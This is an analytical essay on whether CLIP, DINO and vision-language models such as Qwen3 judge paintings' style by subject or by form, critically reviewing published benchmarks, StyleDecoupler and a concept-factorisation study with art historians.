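Newer models have largely replaced ImageNet networks as the starting point for classifying paintings. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. DINO and its successors learned from images alone, by giving altered copies of the same image the same representation. Vision-language models, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3, give written answers to questions about a picture. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) points out that art-history platforms now routinely use CLIP without adapting it, often with little understanding of whether it encodes formal or iconographic concepts.

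CLIP and DINO didn't learn from ImageNet's object names, so they might favour content less than classifiers that did. Most of the newer models are transformers, so findings about them may not apply to convolutional networks. CLIP can be used to check this in part, because OpenAI also released versions with convolutional image networks.

### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. The image network turns picture $i$ into a list of numbers $u_i$, and the text network turns its caption into a list $v_i$ of the same size. Both lists are scaled to length 1, so $u_i \cdot v_i$ is their cosine similarity. During training, CLIP receives $N$ pictures with their captions and tries to raise the probability of choosing the right caption for each picture:

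$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how sharply CLIP distinguishes between similar captions. Training also does the reverse, choosing the right picture for each caption.

Suppose one batch contains a painting of water lilies among photographs of cars, cakes and dogs. The model can pick out the right caption from the subject alone, whether Monet or a beginner painted the lilies. Brushwork helps only if the subject leaves some doubt and the caption mentions the brushwork, a painter or a style.

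In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP on 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. CLIP had to match each work with a short summary of the gallery's description in one task, and with a phrase such as "an artwork in Baroque style" in the other. The table shows how often four of the versions ranked the right text first.

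| Image network in CLIP | Right description | Right style |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, smallest | 66.3% | 35.4% |
| Convolutional, largest | 82.8% | 34.3% |
| Transformer, smallest | 67.8% | 31.6% |
| Transformer, largest | 81.4% | 45.7% |

The convolutional versions have the same gap between their scores for descriptions and styles as the transformers do. Enlarging the convolutional network raised its score for descriptions by about 16 points but did not improve its score for styles.

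It would be a mistake to read the gap as content against form, though. Asperti and colleagues told the program that wrote the summaries to keep the style and period as well as the subject. The summary for a van Gogh self-portrait even names the painter and mentions the long, parallel strokes. Sensitivity to form would therefore help with the descriptions too. A summary also contains many details that fit only one picture, while neighbouring styles are hard to tell apart. CLIP often confused Impressionism with Post-Impressionism and Baroque with Rococo, and the largest transformer had the right style among its top five for 83.1% of works. (Always answering "Baroque" would be right for about 23% of the works that have a style label.)

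The style task also requires CLIP to connect what it encodes with the name of a style. Ashton compared CLIP's representations of paintings with one another, without style names, and this identified the right style for 87% of pictures, although there were only four possible styles.

Asperti and colleagues base their claim that CLIP ranks objects and scenes above brushwork and palette on a different analysis. They looked for pairs of pictures that were close together in CLIP's representation, where CLIP had classified only one of the two correctly. In the pairs they inspected, the subjects were similar and the styles differed. CLIP narrowly misclassified one Post-Impressionist work, whose similarity was 0.167 to the phrase for its own style and 0.171 to the phrase for "Academic". Asperti and colleagues don't report how often neighbours shared a subject or how often they shared a style, so the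 pairs illustrate the claim but don't show how general it is.

They attribute this to web captions, which usually describe what a picture shows. The explanation fits the way CLIP is trained, but they didn't test it. One could test it by training two copies of CLIP on the same paintings, one with captions about the subject and the other with captions about colour and the handling of paint, and comparing which paintings each copy places close together.

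CLIP encodes some information about form. When two scholars used it to search the Metropolitan Museum's collection for "Rothko", it returned velvety Renaissance silk, which resembles a Rothko only in colour and texture. A search for "Mondrian" returned unrelated objects photographed next to a colour calibration card, which resembles a Mondrian only in its coloured rectangles.

CLIP's results on content are also uneven. Asperti and colleagues compared its scores with people's ratings of how well AI-generated paintings followed their prompts. The correlation was at most 0.44, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.7. People marked down one picture because it was supposed to show two knights fighting and the second was missing, but CLIP's score did not reflect the omission.

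### How much style is there in DINO?

DINO trains two networks together, a student and a teacher. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes how the student learns to match the teacher's output for differently altered versions of the same image. The alterations include crops, colour changes and blur, which teach a network to ignore much of a picture's form. Training without labels in this way might therefore make a network favour content more.

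In *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, researchers matched each picture in a synthetic test set to the one with the most similar representation, then checked whether the two had the same subject or the same style.

| Model | Nearest picture has the same subject | Nearest picture has the same style |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 70.2% | 27.4% |
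| ALIGN, trained with captions | 68.6% | 38.8% |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 58.9% | 39.6% |

Pictures with the same subject compete with pictures in the same style to be the nearest neighbour, so these figures are closer to measuring which of the two a model favours than what it encodes. In all three models, the nearest neighbour shares the subject more often than the style, and the gap is widest in DINOv2. The models differ in a similar way on real pictures. DINOv2's nearest neighbour had the right label more often than CLIP's on ImageNet (76.3% against 70.1%), but less often on WikiArt (51.6% against 68.1%).

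Some of the preference for "subject" may be a preference for composition. The image generator that made the pictures followed a rough outline drawing as well as a text prompt, so two pictures with the same content label can share the placement and contours of everything in them, and these are partly matters of form.

For CLIP, the result also depends on the measure. When the researchers clustered the representations and compared the clusters with the labels, CLIP's clusters agreed more with the style labels (0.58) than with the subject labels (0.37), on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps pictures in the same style lie in the same broad region of CLIP's representation, and the closest neighbours within that region share a subject. DINOv2 favoured subject on this measure as well (0.62 against 0.15).

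Even so, DINOv2 encodes much more style than its nearest neighbours show. The researchers trained a second network to separate style from content in DINOv2's frozen representations. With one version of their method, the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour had the same style rose from 27.4% to 73.0%, on subjects the second network hadn't been trained on. The second network could use only what DINOv2 had already encoded, so the style information must have been there from the start. DINOv2 also did slightly better than CLIP at matching photographs of textures (75.8% against 74.7%), so its training hasn't made it insensitive to surfaces in general.

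Other researchers, who were developing a way to insert objects into pictures of a different style, argue that the newer DINOv3 captures style better than other general-purpose models but still mixes it with content. They compared the similarity of two pictures with the same style but different subjects to that of two pictures with the same subject but different styles.

| Model | Same style, different subject | Same subject, different style | Difference |
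|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.871 | 0.903 | −0.032 |
| CSD, trained specifically to describe style | 0.836 | 0.906 | −0.071 |
| CLIP | 0.848 | 0.950 | −0.102 |
| SigLIP2, trained with captions | 0.755 | 0.923 | −0.168 |

Every difference is negative, so a shared subject made pictures more alike than a shared style did, even in the model trained to describe style. The evidence for entanglement is therefore fairly good, but DINOv3's lead is doubtful. Its figures almost match those for its middle layers (12 to 14 of 24). In layers 18 to 20, the difference is −0.257, worse than for any other model in the table. If the other models' figures come from their final output, the comparison is unfair, because their middle layers might also have done better.

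The drop between the middle and late layers matters for anyone using DINOv3 to study painting, because representations from the late layers are much more strongly organised by subject than those from the middle layers.

### Does CLIP minus DINO leave style?

*StyleDecoupler* tries to isolate style by subtracting the information DINO encodes from what CLIP encodes. It assumes that CLIP encodes both content and style, while DINO encodes mainly content.

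The two models describe pictures with unrelated lists of numbers, so the method first trains DINOv2 to use the same space as CLIP. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then writes one description of each picture's style and another of its content. The method adds CLIP's representation of the style description to its representation of the picture, which gives a style vector $s$. It adds CLIP's representation of the content description to DINO's representation of the picture, which gives a content vector $c$. With both vectors scaled to length 1 and $r = s \cdot c$ as their similarity, the purified style vector is

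$$s' = s - (1 - r)\, r\, c$$

for $r$ between 0 and 1, after which the method rescales $s'$ to length 1.

The factor $(1 - r)$ is meant to preserve some of the natural association between style and content, but it also makes the method remove very little when the two vectors are most similar. The subtraction reduces a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.28, but a similarity of 0.9 only to about 0.88. A full projection would reduce both to zero.

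The method improves searches. On WikiArt, the top result was correct for 58.4% of pictures with CLIP alone and 63.6% with the full method. A result apparently counts as correct if it is another work by the same artist.

| Information used | Top result correct on WikiArt |
|---|---|
| CLIP's image representation | 58.4% |
| With GPT-4o's descriptions | 62.1% |
| With the adapted DINOv2 | 60.8% |
| With both | 63.6% |

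Adding the descriptions to CLIP improved the result by 3.7 points, and adding DINOv2 as well contributed another 1.5. The subtraction seems to help, but the text accounts for most of the improvement. A higher score in a search for artists also doesn't show that the remaining vector contains only form, because artists have favourite subjects too.

The assumption that DINO encodes only content is too strong. A classifier using DINOv2's frozen features distinguished a person's brushwork from a robot's with about 85% accuracy in Chen and Alves-Oliveira's small greyscale patches, which should have been impossible if those features encoded only content. Ashton's experiment also suggests that DINOv2 encodes more than content, because it did about as well as the small version of CLIP on three of the four movements when the painter's other works were excluded.

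| Frozen model | Abstract Expressionism | Cubism | Impressionism | Surrealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 85% | 80% | 90% | 51% |
| CLIP, large | 95% | 84% | 93% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | 91% | 76% | 88% | 38% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 54% | 76% | 81% | 50% |

DINOv2 fell well behind only on Surrealism, which Ashton thinks is united more by a shared idea, the depiction of dream logic, than by a shared appearance. A model that encoded only content should have done worse on the movements whose works look alike. But subject matter could explain part of the result, since the absence of recognisable objects might be enough to identify Abstract Expressionism.

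Subtracting DINO would therefore remove some form along with the content, and it could also leave some content behind. CLIP can learn from captions that a woman in blue with a child is the Virgin Mary, but DINO is trained without captions. The remainder, which is whatever CLIP encodes and DINO doesn't, may include iconography as well as style.

The older network and the newer models differ most clearly on Abstract Expressionism, where the ResNet-50 scored 54%. Ashton suggests that gestural abstraction gives such a network texture without the objects it was trained to recognise. This is plausible, but the models differ in architecture, size and training pictures, so the comparison can't show whether convolution, object labels or something else causes the difference.

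### Models that recognise the painter

A vision-language model can also judge style by recognising the painter and recalling what it has learned about them. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models received one painting and had to find another in the same style. An answer counted as correct if the same painter had made both. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which reasoned in writing before it answered, was right 73.0% of the time for painters it could identify and 37.2% for those it couldn't.

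The paper takes this as a sign that the model compares painters' names instead of the images themselves. Well-known painters may also have more distinctive styles. The works of painters the model could identify were easier to tell apart in its internal representations too, which is consistent with either explanation. GPT-4o's descriptions may have helped StyleDecoupler so much partly because GPT-4o recognised the painters.

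Recognition of famous paintings complicates any test of subject matter against form. If a model identifies a famous Monet and has learned that Monet was an Impressionist, its correct answer is weak evidence that it can recognise Impressionist subjects or brushwork in an unfamiliar painting.

### Breaking a style judgement into concepts

Limpijankit and colleagues tried to find out which visual features two vision-language models, Qwen3 and the older LLaVA-1.5, use when they name a style. One of their collections contained 2,500 WikiArt pictures, divided equally among Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. Qwen3 named the right style for 71% of them, about the same as GPT-5 (69%), while LLaVA-1.5 was right for 39%.

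They asked the model to name the style of each patch separately (16 per picture, 40,000 in all). They recorded the model's internal activations as it began to write the name, and arranged them in a table $Z$ with one column per patch. They then factorised the table:

$$Z \approx UV, \qquad V \geq 0$$

Each of the 128 columns of $U$ is a recurring pattern of activation, which the researchers call a concept. The matching column of $V$ gives the strength of that concept in each patch. The method favours solutions in which most strengths are near zero, so that only a few concepts describe each patch. To find out what a concept represents, the researchers looked at the 24 patches in which it was strongest.

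The linear probe predicted Qwen3's answers about single patches, not whole pictures, with up to 95% accuracy. When its input showed only which concepts were above a threshold, it was still right 85% of the time. The probe also worked for LLaVA-1.5, even with concepts from its early layers, but that was probably because LLaVA-1.5 gave the same one or two answers nearly all the time.

The method cuts the pictures into patches, which can contain a face, some sky or crosshatching, but not the arrangement of the whole canvas. If Qwen3 uses the height of the horizon or a receding diagonal, none of the 128 concepts is likely to show it, so the method probably understates the role of form.

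### Do the concepts cause the answer?

Blurring the patches most closely tied to a style made the model less likely to name that style, but the blur hid both subject and form. In one seascape that Qwen3 had labelled Romantic, the blur covered a ship, blue water and birds.

A second test comes closer to separating subject from form. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the model's activations for a patch and left the others in place:

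$$h' = h - a_i u_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $u_i$ is the concept's pattern and $a_i$ is its strength in the patch. They then let the model finish its answer, measured how much the probability of each style changed, and compared this with the change from removing random patterns of equal size. The more strongly the probe associated a concept with a style, the more removing that concept tended to lower the style's probability (rank correlation −0.71).

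Most of the concepts mix what is depicted with how it is depicted, which makes it hard for this test to remove "forest" and leave "soft light". For example, one concept that the historians on the team examined consisted mainly of patches from Rococo works, and most of these patches showed details of women, so removing it would take away both a subject and a manner. One of the historians had already sorted all 128 concepts by whether content, form or style mainly united their patches. Comparing the average effect of removing the content concepts with that of removing the form concepts would test directly, if roughly, which matters more to the model. However, Limpijankit and colleagues report only the overall correlation.

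### What six art historians thought

Six art historians from the research team judged the concepts. In the first study, three of them rated each concept from 1 to 5 for coherence, and 93 of the 128 concepts (73%) received a majority score of at least 3. Agreement between the raters was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the second study, all six judged 50 works, ten from each style. With each work they saw three concepts, some that the method associated with it and others chosen at random, and they did not know which were which. They first named the work's style, then judged whether each concept appeared in the work and whether it was relevant to the style.

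Of the 75 concepts that the method had linked to a work, the historians considered 22 (29%) irrelevant to the style the model had named. They considered more than 90% of the random concepts irrelevant, so the method's choices were far better than chance. (Limpijankit and colleagues' conclusion says that 73% were relevant, but their own counts give 71%.)

Some of the 29% may not be due to the model. The researchers identified each work's general motif and picked the patch concepts most distinctive of that motif, rather than taking concepts directly from the work, so a concept was sometimes missing from the work itself. The historians could not find 13 of the 75 concepts in the works, and they would have had little reason to call those relevant.

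The historians also disagreed about the styles. Agreement among the six was 0.52, and the average agreement between one historian and the WikiArt label was 0.55. These figures are kappa values:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Each of the five styles had ten works, so if the historians chose only among those five, $p_e$ is 0.2. A kappa of 0.55 then means that, on average, a historian agreed with WikiArt's labels for $0.2 + 0.55 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the works.

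Qwen3 matched WikiArt's style labels for 71% of the full collection. The 50 works are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them so that the model was right on about 70% of them, but the model seems to agree with WikiArt at least as often as a trained historian does. This doesn't show that it is better at recognising style, because it may have learned WikiArt's labelling habits, or recognised individual pictures, from its training data. And where experts disagree with a label, a model that gives a different one isn't necessarily wrong.

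### Forests and Romanticism

Limpijankit and colleagues identify "content bias" as a common reason the historians and the model disagreed. Their main example is a concept made up of trees and forests, which the model associated with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Nature is important in Romantic art, but a forest alone did not suggest Romanticism to the historians.

The example fits the measurements of CLIP and DINOv2, but it comes from a set of selected cases, and the researchers didn't count how often content caused the errors. The patches of forest may also share dark greens or soft light, so the model could be responding partly to form. And if the Romantic painters in WikiArt painted more forests than the others, a forest helps predict the label, whether or not art historians consider it part of the style.

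The model also made connections that are hard to classify as either content or form. One concept consisted mostly of Gustave Doré's black-and-white illustrations to Dante. The model used it when it correctly labelled a colour painting by Dante Gabriel Rossetti as Romantic, and again when it wrongly labelled Pieter Bruegel the Elder's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque. The Rossetti differs from the Doré prints in colour, medium and subject, and the historians could make sense of the connection only by looking at the other concepts the model had used for that painting.

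Realist paintings of forests would be a simple test of the bias. Qwen3 classified only 58% of the Realist works correctly, and some of the concepts it associated with Romanticism came from pictures that WikiArt labels as Realist. If it labels Realist forests as Romantic much more often than Realist streets and interiors, the subject is probably influencing its classification. The historians would need to label the same pictures, because they thought WikiArt's boundary between the two styles was unclear.
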